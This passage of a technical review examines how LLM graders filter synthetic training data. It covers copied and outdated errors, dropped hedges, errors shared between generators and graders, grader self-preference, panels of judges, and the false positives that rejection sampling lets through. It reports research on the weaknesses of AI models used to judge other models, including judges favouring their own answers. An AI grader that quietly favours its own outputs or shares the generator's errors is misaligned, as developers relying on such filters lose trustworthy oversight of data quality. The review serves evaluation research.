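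The same models were also poor at sorting the records into true, false and fictional. The best was right 54% of the time, and guessing would give about 33%. Two graders that had to classify the sentences they were scoring could not do it reliably either. Models can, however, correct errors about famous facts. Given a record that put the Battle of White Mountain in 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, which a faithfulness check would reject.

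Checking against an independent reference answer would expose a copied error. A search would too, unless the pages it finds contain the same error from the same source.

Graders can miss claims that were true when the source was written but are now out of date. Suppose a web page from 2019 describes the Ashby Falls school district, and the district merged with its neighbor in 2025. A rewrite of that page in the present tense is now false, but the source supports it, and so would a reference answer from 2019. A grader whose training data ends in 2024 would have no information about the merger. Only a recent document or a search that takes account of dates would expose the error.

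The same gap can make a grader reject new facts. He and colleagues used documents from after February 2025, later than the training data of the models they tested. In a sentence about a company releasing its report for the first quarter of 2025, GPT-4o flagged the year as an impossible date. He and colleagues attributed this to general oversensitivity, but the model's older training data probably contributed. This single example doesn't show how often graders make such mistakes. If such mistakes were common, a filter would remove recent facts while keeping outdated ones.

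### False premises in the question

In Self-Instruct, the generator writes the questions as well as the answers, so a question can contain a false premise. Asked "Why did Ashby Falls lose its status as county seat in 1902?", the generator may give a plausible answer about a railway or a fire, even if the town was never a county seat. A student model trained on the pair learns the false premise along with the answer.

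A reference answer seldom exposes a false premise, because whoever wrote it was answering the same question. The source document may not mention the county seat, and an omission is weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction. A search for the county's history would settle the matter, but only if the grader checks the question as well as the answer. Including the question in the prompt may not be enough. When Kumar and colleagues varied their judge's inputs, adding the source raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points, while adding the question improved neither detection nor the rate of false alarms. Their experiment did not test false premises separately, so this evidence is indirect.

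Models sometimes catch a false premise when it contradicts facts they learned in training. In the experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout did not accept a record that dated an album by the singer Karel Kryl to 1848, because that was before his birth. A false claim about a small town's county seat creates no such contradiction.

### Hearsay that becomes fact

A source might read, "According to local legend, a shipwrecked sailor founded Ashby Falls," and its rewrite, "A shipwrecked sailor founded Ashby Falls." The rewrite keeps every name but states the legend as fact.

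In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) studied this change in the short memory notes that AI agents write from conversations and read later. These notes are not training data, but writing them is similar to rewriting a web page, because a model condenses one text into another and a later model relies on the result. In one case, a memory system received the message "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" and stored a note that Alice had become an administrator around late July or early August 2026. The note left out that this was a rumor and added a date that the message never gave.

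Kwon labelled 44 real notes by whether they would mislead a later reader and judged that 20 would. Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw each note with its source and applied the same test, missed 14 of the 20. The larger Claude Sonnet 5 missed 10. Haiku raised no false alarms, and Sonnet raised about one. Haiku did far better on 46 examples that Kwon wrote with unusual expressions of doubt, catching 24 of the 26 misleading ones.

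The grader's explanations suggest why. When Haiku passed a bad note, it often explained that the note had kept the core fact. It had checked whether the claim survived but paid little attention to how certain the claim was. Using a word list to detect missing hedges and attributions worked better on the real notes, catching 19 of the 20, although about one in four flags was a false alarm. On the unusual expressions, this method caught only 15 of 26, because no list covers every way authors express doubt.

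These samples are small, and one person labelled them. When Kwon labelled 40 notes from a related collection a second time, 28 labels matched the first round. How often the problem occurs also depends heavily on the source text. Of 29 bad notes from business email, 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims, and only 2 had lost a hedge or other qualification. In conversations that Kwon had built around hearsay, 11 of 20 had lost one. Rewrites of forum posts and local legends are therefore probably at greater risk than rewrites of reference works.

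A grader can catch this error from the source document alone if it compares how certain the source and the rewrite are, as well as what they claim. A reference answer would usually give the same name as the rewrite and so confirm the error. A search may make things worse, since many pages repeat a popular legend.

### Misleading omissions

A text can mislead without containing a false sentence. If an article reports that the Ashby Falls mill reopened a month after a flood but omits that the mill closed for good the following year, each sentence still passes a fact check.

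Kumar and colleagues give a real example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer, which looked commendably cautious, found nothing wrong in three separate attempts. It flagged the answer and pointed to the price range when it was also shown the passages.

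Graders have trouble detecting omissions even when they have a source, as the study of AI-written clinical notes showed. In FinED-Bench, GPT-4o found about half of the missing elements, but most of its omission flags were wrong. The benchmark's documents came without a source, so the task required knowledge of what such documents usually contain.

To find an omission, a grader has to pick out what matters in the source and look for it in the new text, rather than check the new text claim by claim. A reference answer can also help, but only if it includes the point the generator left out.

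### True claims that graders reject

Extra evidence lowers ψ, but it can also lead a grader to reject true text. Devasier and colleagues had two graders, Llama 3.3 70B and a large Qwen3 model, check about 104,000 generated claims against the exact data behind each one. At first Llama marked any claim containing a rounded number as false, such as "about 5%" when the table gave 4.96%. The researchers changed the prompt to allow minor rounding, but for 16% of the claims, at least one grader still did not return "true". Small rounding differences accounted for most of the Qwen3 model's "false" verdicts.

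People often round numbers, so a filter like this removes natural phrasing and keeps sentences with overly exact figures. It also lets some poor claims through. Native speakers reviewed 317 claims that both graders had accepted, and rated about 90% of the English, Chinese and Spanish ones good, but only 66% of the Hindi ones. Some of the faults were in the wording, so the rate of factual errors was lower than these ratings suggest.

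Graders given reference answers also accept few wrong answers and reject many right ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) describes a grader that compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. Human raters judged 28% of GPT-4o's answers wrong. The grader accepted only 3% of these, but it rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were less specific than the official answers. Filtering with this grader would have cut the error rate from 28% to about 1.4%, a far better result than any grader working from memory achieved in the experiments above.

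*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports similar figures for general knowledge. Grading against references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For example, an answer key may name only one of a town's two founders. For 26 answers that were marked wrong against the references but that people judged right, graders with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while graders with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. These results support accepting answers that match the reference and looking for further evidence before rejecting those that do not.

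Graders do not always use the reference answer they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told graders to mark against them. The graders became much less reliable because they fell back on what they had learned in training, and the usual prompt changes did not fix this. Ignoring a false reference doesn't make a dataset less accurate, but the same habit could lead a grader to override a correct reference when its own knowledge is wrong, which is when a developer most needs the reference. A program that compares short answers word for word doesn't have this weakness, though it rejects more paraphrases.

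References also work better for some tasks than others. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, however, adding a correct reference summary to the source article erased 82% of the precision gained from the article alone. Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, so a judge that treats one as the standard will find fault with the other.

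### Search and longer reasoning

Many of the graders in these experiments were small or fairly old, and few could search. A current model with time to reason and access to the web may well catch most of the errors they missed. The results so far support part of this claim.

Reasoning helps when the evidence is already in the text. In FinED-Bench, Qwen3-14B's F1 score rose from 27% without reasoning to 43% with it. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, since the share of errors found rose only from 29% to 38%. For missing elements, that share fell from 31% to 19%, though it rose slightly for the smaller Qwen3-8B. On a small English version of the benchmark, GPT-5 performed best, finding half of the errors.

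Newer graders are also better, but more thinking does not always improve them further. Kochelka and colleagues compared several with human ratings of faithfulness, using weighted kappa, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance:

| Grader | 540 examples used to tune the prompt | 108 new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
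| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

The choice of grader made a large difference here, while higher effort helped GPT-5.6 Sol on only one of the two sets. All of these graders could see the record. Without it, a model cannot reason its way to a founding date it never learned. Similarly, in the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, a more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source.

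Search addresses that problem more directly, if it finds the right page. Kumar and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer questions with different supporting material. It was right 45% of the time with no material, 95% with all of the relevant material and 20% with irrelevant material. Grading is a different task, but bad evidence hurt there too. A plausible but wrong document raised the number of false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents did less harm, lowering the share of errors the judge found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. A search can therefore return many irrelevant pages and still be useful, as long as the right page is among them.

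Graders that look up evidence often fail to find it for obscure facts. Devasier and colleagues built a fact-checking system on Qwen3-30B-A3B that had to find the right table among 434 and then extract the right figures. It chose the right table for 32% of the claims it checked and retrieved the right data for 18%. On a smaller, human-reviewed set, its verdicts were right 15.5% of the time, and 36% when the researchers gave it the correct table. Without reasoning, these figures were 11.3% and 26.4%. The tables averaged almost 600,000 rows, which makes this harder than looking up a town's founding date, and a stronger model would surely do better. But the facts that a grader is least likely to know also tend to have the fewest pages about them.

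Search helps less with hearsay and omissions, because the grader already has the evidence but has been asked the wrong question about it. Kwon tried asking a model only whether a sentence expressed doubt or named a source, and left the comparison to a program. On expert-labelled sentences, the model recognized 79% of hedges and 60% of attributions, both about 15 points more than the word list. But on real notes that the word list had passed, the model's extra flags were all wrong.

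The table shows which evidence can expose each type of error.

| Error type | Reference answer | Source document | Search | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure fact | Yes, if it covers the claim | Yes, if it covers the claim | If it finds the right record | From memory, a model accepted 12.7% of true claims and 9.0% of false ones (Devasier and colleagues) |
| Small change of date, number or name | Only in the detail the question asks for | Yes | If it finds the right page | GPT-5.4 found 38.8% of altered words without search (Iwamoto and colleagues) |
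| Fact that has since changed | Only if recent | Only if recent | Yes, if the grader checks dates | One example of a correct 2025 date that GPT-4o rejected (He and colleagues) |
| False premise | Seldom | If it contradicts the premise | Yes, if the grader checks the question | Indirect: seeing the question did not improve detection (Kumar and colleagues) |
| Dropped hedge or attribution | Seldom | Yes, if the grader compares certainty | Seldom | Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of 20 misleading notes, and Sonnet 5 missed 10 (Kwon) |
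| Error copied from the source | Yes, if independent | No | Yes, if other pages are independent | Faithfulness averaged 4.44 out of 5 for false input and 4.49 for true input (Kochelka and colleagues) |
| Misleading omission | Only if complete | Yes, if the grader starts from the source | Sometimes | GPT-4o found 49% of missing elements and Qwen3-14B found 19%, without a source (He and colleagues) |

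## Why generators and graders make the same mistakes

A grader that learned a false date does more harm than one that never learned the date and can only guess. Suppose a popular travel site wrongly says that settlers founded Ashby Falls in 1874, and the generator and the grader both trained on that page. The generator writes 1,000 short texts about the town, with the wrong date in 200 of them and the true date in the rest. The grader accepts 90% of the texts with the wrong date and only 30% of those with the true one. The filter keeps 180 false texts and 240 true ones, so filtering raises the share of errors from 20% to 43%.

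Averages over a whole dataset can hide this. Suppose facts of this kind account for 50 of 1,000 answers, again with a fifth of them wrong, and the grader treats the other 950 as the town-history grader did. The overall error rate still falls from 20% to about 10%. A developer who measured only that rate would conclude that the filter works, which is true for most facts.

### What counts as a shared error

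A shared error is a mistake that models make together more often than they would by chance. Inaccurate models often fail on the same questions even when their mistakes are unrelated. If two such models are each wrong 40% of the time, both will be wrong on 16% of the questions. Accurate models can also seem more alike than they are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of the questions.

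Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy. They start from an older measure called error consistency:

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share that their accuracies alone would produce. If the two 90% models matched on 91% of the questions, the result would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A result of zero would mean that the models matched no more often than chance predicts. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, has the same form but compares the probabilities the models give to each possible answer. Two models that choose different wrong answers therefore count as disagreeing. This matters for a filter because a grader that has learned the wrong founding date, 1862, has a reason to reject 1874, which is also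 wrong.

A grader can also favor text in a familiar style, which is a separate problem. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained a student model on each set of answers, and had the three original models judge the students against one another. For each pair of judges, they measured how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of both judges' win rates for that student. The excess was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but there was almost none for GPT-4o and Llama. It was 19% to 22% when the student's training data came from a model that had itself trained on the judge's output, 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the generator's series, and 2.8% when the judge came from another series by the same developer.

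This bias seems to have little to do with facts. It was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems, and rewriting the replies to remove their style or format cut it by nearly half for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge. A grader that favors a certain style would presumably favor it with either founding date, so φ and ψ would both rise, whereas a shared factual error raises ψ and lowers φ.

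Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favor its own answers. It may reflect the answers' style or the grader's errors, or the answers may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated these cases by using questions with known answers. When only one of two answers was right and a large model preferred its own, its answer was usually the right one. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its rival was right, it still chose its own answer 73% of the time on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and 86% of the time in mathematics. This bias is relevant to self-grading, where every wrong answer the grader sees is its own. It shrank when graders reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

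Newer graders still show self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. The size of the effect depends on whether it is measured by points or by rank. One GPT judge, Terra, gave its own answers fewer points than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Both can be true if a judge gives low scores to all answers but even lower ones to its competitors'.

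### How often models agree on a wrong answer

The largest study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
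|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Measuring agreement only on questions that both models get wrong keeps accurate models from seeming alike just because both are usually right. But comparing that agreement with random choice probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so unrelated test-takers would also tend to pick the same ones. Some answer keys are wrong too, and two models that both gave the true answer would then count as sharing an error. The plausibility of the wrong options matters less for filtering, because a false claim that both models accept passes the filter whatever made it plausible.

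When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. This is probably because companies reuse training data, methods and sometimes whole models. A shared base architecture added another 8 points on HuggingFace. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. In the regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, and about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

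Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

There is only limited evidence that better models share errors because they have stopped making careless mistakes, which vary from model to model, but still fail on hard questions, which every model gets wrong. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and later work on graders found that adjusting for difficulty changed the correlations little. Similar training data and training methods are plausible causes, but none of these experiments isolates their effects.

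Gaps in training data may explain why different models invent some of the same facts. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, a 2026 study, examines false names in code written in the programming language Rust. In the study, 55% of the made-up module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other made-up names. The researchers suggest that models have seen too little about the real modules and fill the gap in similar ways.

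Strong associations can also lead models to the same falsehood. If a region's best-known mill town dates from 1874, several models might give that year for Ashby Falls. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested questions in which a prominent but wrong candidate competes with the right one. At least one of eight model settings failed on 1,489 of the 2,925 questions, but all eight failed on only 10, mostly about people's education, awards and positions. An error can pass a filter with one generator and one grader if just those two models share it, which happens more often than all eight making the same mistake.

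*HalluScore* (2026) reports that, on factual questions, two Qwen models overlapped on 69.8% of their hallucinations, two DeepSeek models on 65.8% and two Claude models on 61.6%. These percentages count failures on the same question, whether or not the false answers matched, and models that hallucinated more also overlapped more. These overlaps are weaker evidence of shared error than the rates from Kim and colleagues, although *HalluScore*'s questions are closer to the facts in a typical synthetic dataset.

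### What a panel of graders adds

Developers can use several graders and keep only what most or all of them accept. In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) built test questions this way, discarding a new step in a mathematics problem if any model in a mixed group got a different answer. Such panels remove mistakes that only one grader makes. They work less well on errors the graders share, and statisticians have a simple formula for how much shared errors reduce the benefit of adding graders.

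Give each grader a 1 for every item it judges wrongly and a 0 for every other item, and let ρ be the average correlation between two graders' lists. If each list has variance σ², the panel's average has variance (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). An average over m independent graders would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of graders:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent graders. Adding graders raises this number toward a limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.21 no panel of any size could be equivalent to more than 4.8 independent graders.

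| Graders | ρ = 0.21 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two replies in 1,133 pairs with trusted labels. Five small open models, each used with two prompts, had an error correlation of 0.21. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were far more accurate, at 91% to 93% on a subset of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing providers did not lower the correlation, which averaged 0.42 for leading models from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models.

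The errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, so a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, while the six leading models alone were equivalent to 1.9. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding graders with independent errors helps only if those graders are also reasonably accurate.

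The effective number also doesn't show which errors the graders share. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness shared by some graders by reversing the reference labels on pairs where that weakness affected the votes. The majority vote became less reliable, but the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

Graders also share errors when they have a text to check against. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task close to checking a rewrite against its source. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost always have been right. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected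 if their errors were independent. On three datasets, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. However, Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of these errors are defensible readings.

In a variant of the town-history example, the filter keeps an answer only if every grader accepts it. Suppose 40 of the 200 wrong answers repeat misconceptions that all the graders share, and each grader independently accepts a quarter of the other 160. Each grader still accepts 80 wrong answers, or 40%, and 95% of the right ones. With three graders, about 43 wrong answers and 686 right ones survive, for an error rate of 5.8%. If the graders shared no misconceptions but each still accepted 40% of the wrong answers, the error rate would be 1.8%. With ten graders who share the misconceptions, it rises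 to 7.7%, because the 40 shared errors remain while each added grader rejects more right answers.

The number of shared errors depends on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers considered four of the six to be real shared errors, and traced them to common conventions or rules of thumb. These results are fairly encouraging for panels, at least in mathematics, where models are unlikely to agree on the same wrong number unless they reason in the same way. They may agree more easily on the wrong founding date for a town, because there are only a few plausible dates and some of the wrong ones may be on the web.

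Graders of different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model graders on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. Decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. On the 84 items where Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict on a graded scale, the language models repeated its mistake in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Letting a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and sending the rest to a language model saved money, but because the graders shared so many errors, it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader.

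Most of these judgments concerned the quality of essays and conversations. Human raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident errors by Jev that had several ratings, and they may have followed conventions that the graders never saw. The result is better evidence that different designs share habits of judgment than that they share false facts. The Decider may also have inherited some of those habits, because its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model related to one of the graders, to label synthetic examples.

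### Agreement between models as validation

Some developers test a filter by having a second model judge the same data. *From Procedures to Permissions*, a November 2026 paper, describes a dataset for training AI agents to decide which files and tools their helper agents may use. GLM-5.2 invented the tasks, carried them out and judged the results. Of 4,413 records of completed tasks, 2,871 passed. To check the judge, the researchers drew 100 records at random from the unfiltered set and had GPT-6 Sol judge them under the same instructions. The two models agreed on 91.

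The check does show that replacing GLM-5.2 with GPT-6 Sol would leave the filter's decisions mostly unchanged. The researchers sampled before filtering, so the test covered rejected records as well as accepted ones. GLM-5.2 accepted about 65% of the full set. Two unrelated judges that each accepted 65% would agree about 55% of the time, and the observed agreement is well above that.

Agreement on 91 of 100 verdicts does not show how often GLM-5.2 was right. When two models give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong, so the nine disagreements contain nine errors. Both models could be wrong on any number of the 91 agreements, because nobody compared those verdicts with human labels. If two graders had both learned 1874 as the founding date of Ashby Falls, and that date was wrong, they could agree on every text about Ashby Falls and be wrong about most of them. Measuring accuracy would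 require a sample with trusted human verdicts.

Shared false beliefs are probably less of a danger in this dataset than in one about local history, because the judge had a record of what each agent did and could check whether a helper had opened a forbidden file. The researchers also trained models on a randomly filtered set, and these did worse than models trained on the judge's selection. That comparison supports the filter more directly than the 91% figure does, although it measures the data's usefulness, not the rate of surviving errors.

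### Graders from other developers

Using another company's model as the grader is an easy precaution. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as both generators and graders on nine benchmarks. They measured the gain from filtering as the difference between p and the surviving error rate. In the town-history example, that difference is 10.5 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model graded itself, larger when it graded another model from its own family, and largest when it graded a model from a different family. Graders also accepted more wrong answers from models whose answers resembled their own, even across families.

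Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from grading themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while answering, so a second check by the same model finds little new. Phrases that signal such checking, such as "let me check", appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers.

The benefit of changing families was greater in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. A grader can check a finished Sudoku without being able to solve it, but it has no similar way to check a founding date. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that changing families has a modest benefit, since models from different companies still agreed on wrong answers far more often than they would have by choosing at random. Goel and colleagues found that graders without reference answers were lenient toward models whose errors resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.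 Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

The effect of a new grader depends on whether it replaces the old one or joins it. Replacing the grader in the opening example with the town-history grader would lower the error share from 43% to 9.5%. Requiring both graders to accept would lower it only to 24%, because the old grader would still reject most of the true texts. If the new grader had also learned 1874 and accepted texts at the same rates as the old one, requiring both would raise the share to 69%. These figures assume that the two graders' verdicts are independent among texts that give the same date. A developer who does not know which misconceptions the graders share could therefore make the data worse by requiring a second grader to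 accept each text.

### Graders with access to sources

If the grader in the opening example had a town record to check against, and so accepted 90% of the true texts and 10% of the false ones, the error share would fall from 20% to 2.7%. Giving graders sources and reference answers may also reduce self-preference. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little self-preference when graders were given the correct answer, and attributes this to a clear answer leaving less room for bias.

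The grader must still follow the source when it contradicts what the grader has learned. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones, and the results varied widely by model. On science questions, swapping in a random answer of the same type cut GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points. Reasoning also reduced the loss, from 49 points to about 14 for Qwen3-30B. Graders made most of these mistakes by rejecting answers that matched the new reference.

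Random swaps are an extreme test, because one of them gave someone who wasn't a footballer as the answer to a question about goalkeepers. A plausible swap is more like replacing 1847 with 1874. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o lost between 8 and 22 points on the four datasets and GPT-5 lost at most 1.3. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge in a small set of hand-checked gradings, and warns that GPT-5.2 may have the same problem. That warning is based on a test of question answering, not grading. The GPT-5 results are more direct evidence, and they suggest that a current grader with a good source will usually follow it.

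For text rewritten from web pages, giving the grader the source page will probably help more than using a grader from a different developer, provided the page is correct. In Self-Instruct, a grader from another model family is still better than self-grading, but it may have learned the same false claims about obscure facts, or nothing about them.

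## Why answers found after many attempts are less reliable

In rejection sampling, the generator gets several attempts at each question. With more attempts, more questions get an accepted answer, but most of the added questions are ones the model rarely answers correctly. Accepted answers to these questions are more likely to be false positives, meaning wrong answers that passed the check.

### Easy and hard questions

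Suppose a check accepts every right answer (φ is 100%) and 5% of wrong ones (ψ is 5%). A model answers an easy question correctly in 80% of its attempts and a hard one in 2%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is the surviving error rate for that question alone:

- Easy question: (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.80) = 0.010 / 0.810 ≈ 1.2%
- Hard question: (0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.02) = 0.049 / 0.069 ≈ 71%

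The attempts are independent, so the sixteenth attempt at the hard question is no more likely to be wrong than the first. Extra attempts raise the dataset's error rate because they change which questions are in it. The table shows the expected result for 100 easy and 100 hard questions if the developer keeps the first accepted answer to each.

| Attempts allowed | Easy questions with an accepted answer | Hard questions with an accepted answer | Accepted answers that are wrong |
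|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 7 | 7% |
| 2 | 96 | 13 | 10% |
| 16 | 100 | 68 | 30% |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 36% |

Developers seldom know in advance how hard a question is, but a run of failures is a clue. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that the later the first accepted answer arrives, the more likely it is to be wrong. They assume that ψ is the same for every question, that the check never rejects a right answer, and that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand. Under these assumptions, an answer first accepted on attempt N is wrong with probability

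Nψ / (1 + Nψ)

With ψ at 5%, this is about 5% on the first attempt, 29% on the eighth and 44% on the sixteenth.

The same effect occurs in code. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They then ran the programs that passed the original tests on a much larger set of hidden tests. The share of false positives, programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones, rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and then kept sampling on the hard ones. The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, a difference the researchers could not explain. If the harm from a wrong program is four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts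 or fewer for all four models they analyzed this way.

Much of the trouble came from tasks with poor tests. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure such errors. The researchers had a language model continue stories and used a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They wanted to measure the "rejection sampling failure rate", the share of accepted continuations that still describe an injury when the system keeps sampling until one passes. A simple count on a test set gives too little weight to prompts that rarely produce an accepted continuation, so they generated 100 continuations for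 each prompt, measured the share a that the classifier accepted, and weighted the prompt by 1/a. In the example with easy and hard questions, this weighting would turn the 7% error rate measured on single attempts into the 36% that unlimited sampling produces.

Their own estimates were only 2 to 5 failures per 100,000, but injuries appeared in 2.4% of unfiltered continuations, and the classifier was strict enough to reject about a quarter of the harmless ones. A grader checking obscure facts from memory would do far worse.

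### How often people reject accepted solutions

Rao and colleagues tested their prediction on mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and a program compared the final answers with a reference. The researchers then sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get a mixed outcome, meaning at least one accepted and one rejected solution:

- 2 attempts: one of the first two solutions passed and the other failed.
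- 3–4 attempts: the first two failed, and at least one of the next two passed.
- 5–8 attempts: the first four failed, and at least one of the next four passed.

Three mathematicians with doctorates reviewed 100 accepted solutions drawn at random from each group. Each solution had one reviewer, who did not know which group it came from. Two model graders judged separate random samples of 1,000 per group.

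| Share of accepted solutions judged wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the gap between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the gap between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. The formula above also fits reasonably well. Setting ψ to 19% to match the result for two attempts gives predictions of 37% to 44% for the middle group and 49% to 61% for the last. The measured rates are at or just below the low end of those ranges.

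The sample left out every problem on which the first two attempts both passed, so these figures do not describe the average accepted solution. They also do not mean that half of the final answers were wrong, since all of them had matched the reference. The graders were told to fail any solution with a serious error or an unjustified leap in its reasoning, and most of the human rejections were presumably for similar reasons.

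The results from both model graders showed the same upward trend, but the models flagged far fewer errors than people did. If a developer added Qwen2.5-72B as a second filter and every solution it rejected was wrong, about 42% of the remaining solutions in the last group would still be wrong by the human standard.

### What the extra attempts do to training

To see whether these errors matter, Rao and colleagues trained models by direct preference optimization (DPO). Given two solutions to the same problem, DPO makes the model more likely to write the accepted one and less likely to write the rejected one. They trained in four rounds, each with new attempts at 40,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Its last row shows PACE, which the researchers propose as an alternative to taking more attempts.

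| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.9% | 55.2% | 54.6% |
| N = 2 attempts | 21.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| N = 4 | 21.1% | 57.5% | 56.5% |
| N = 8 | 20.6% | 57.3% | 56.9% |
| N = 16 | 20.7% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| PACE | 22.2% | 57.5% | 57.6% |

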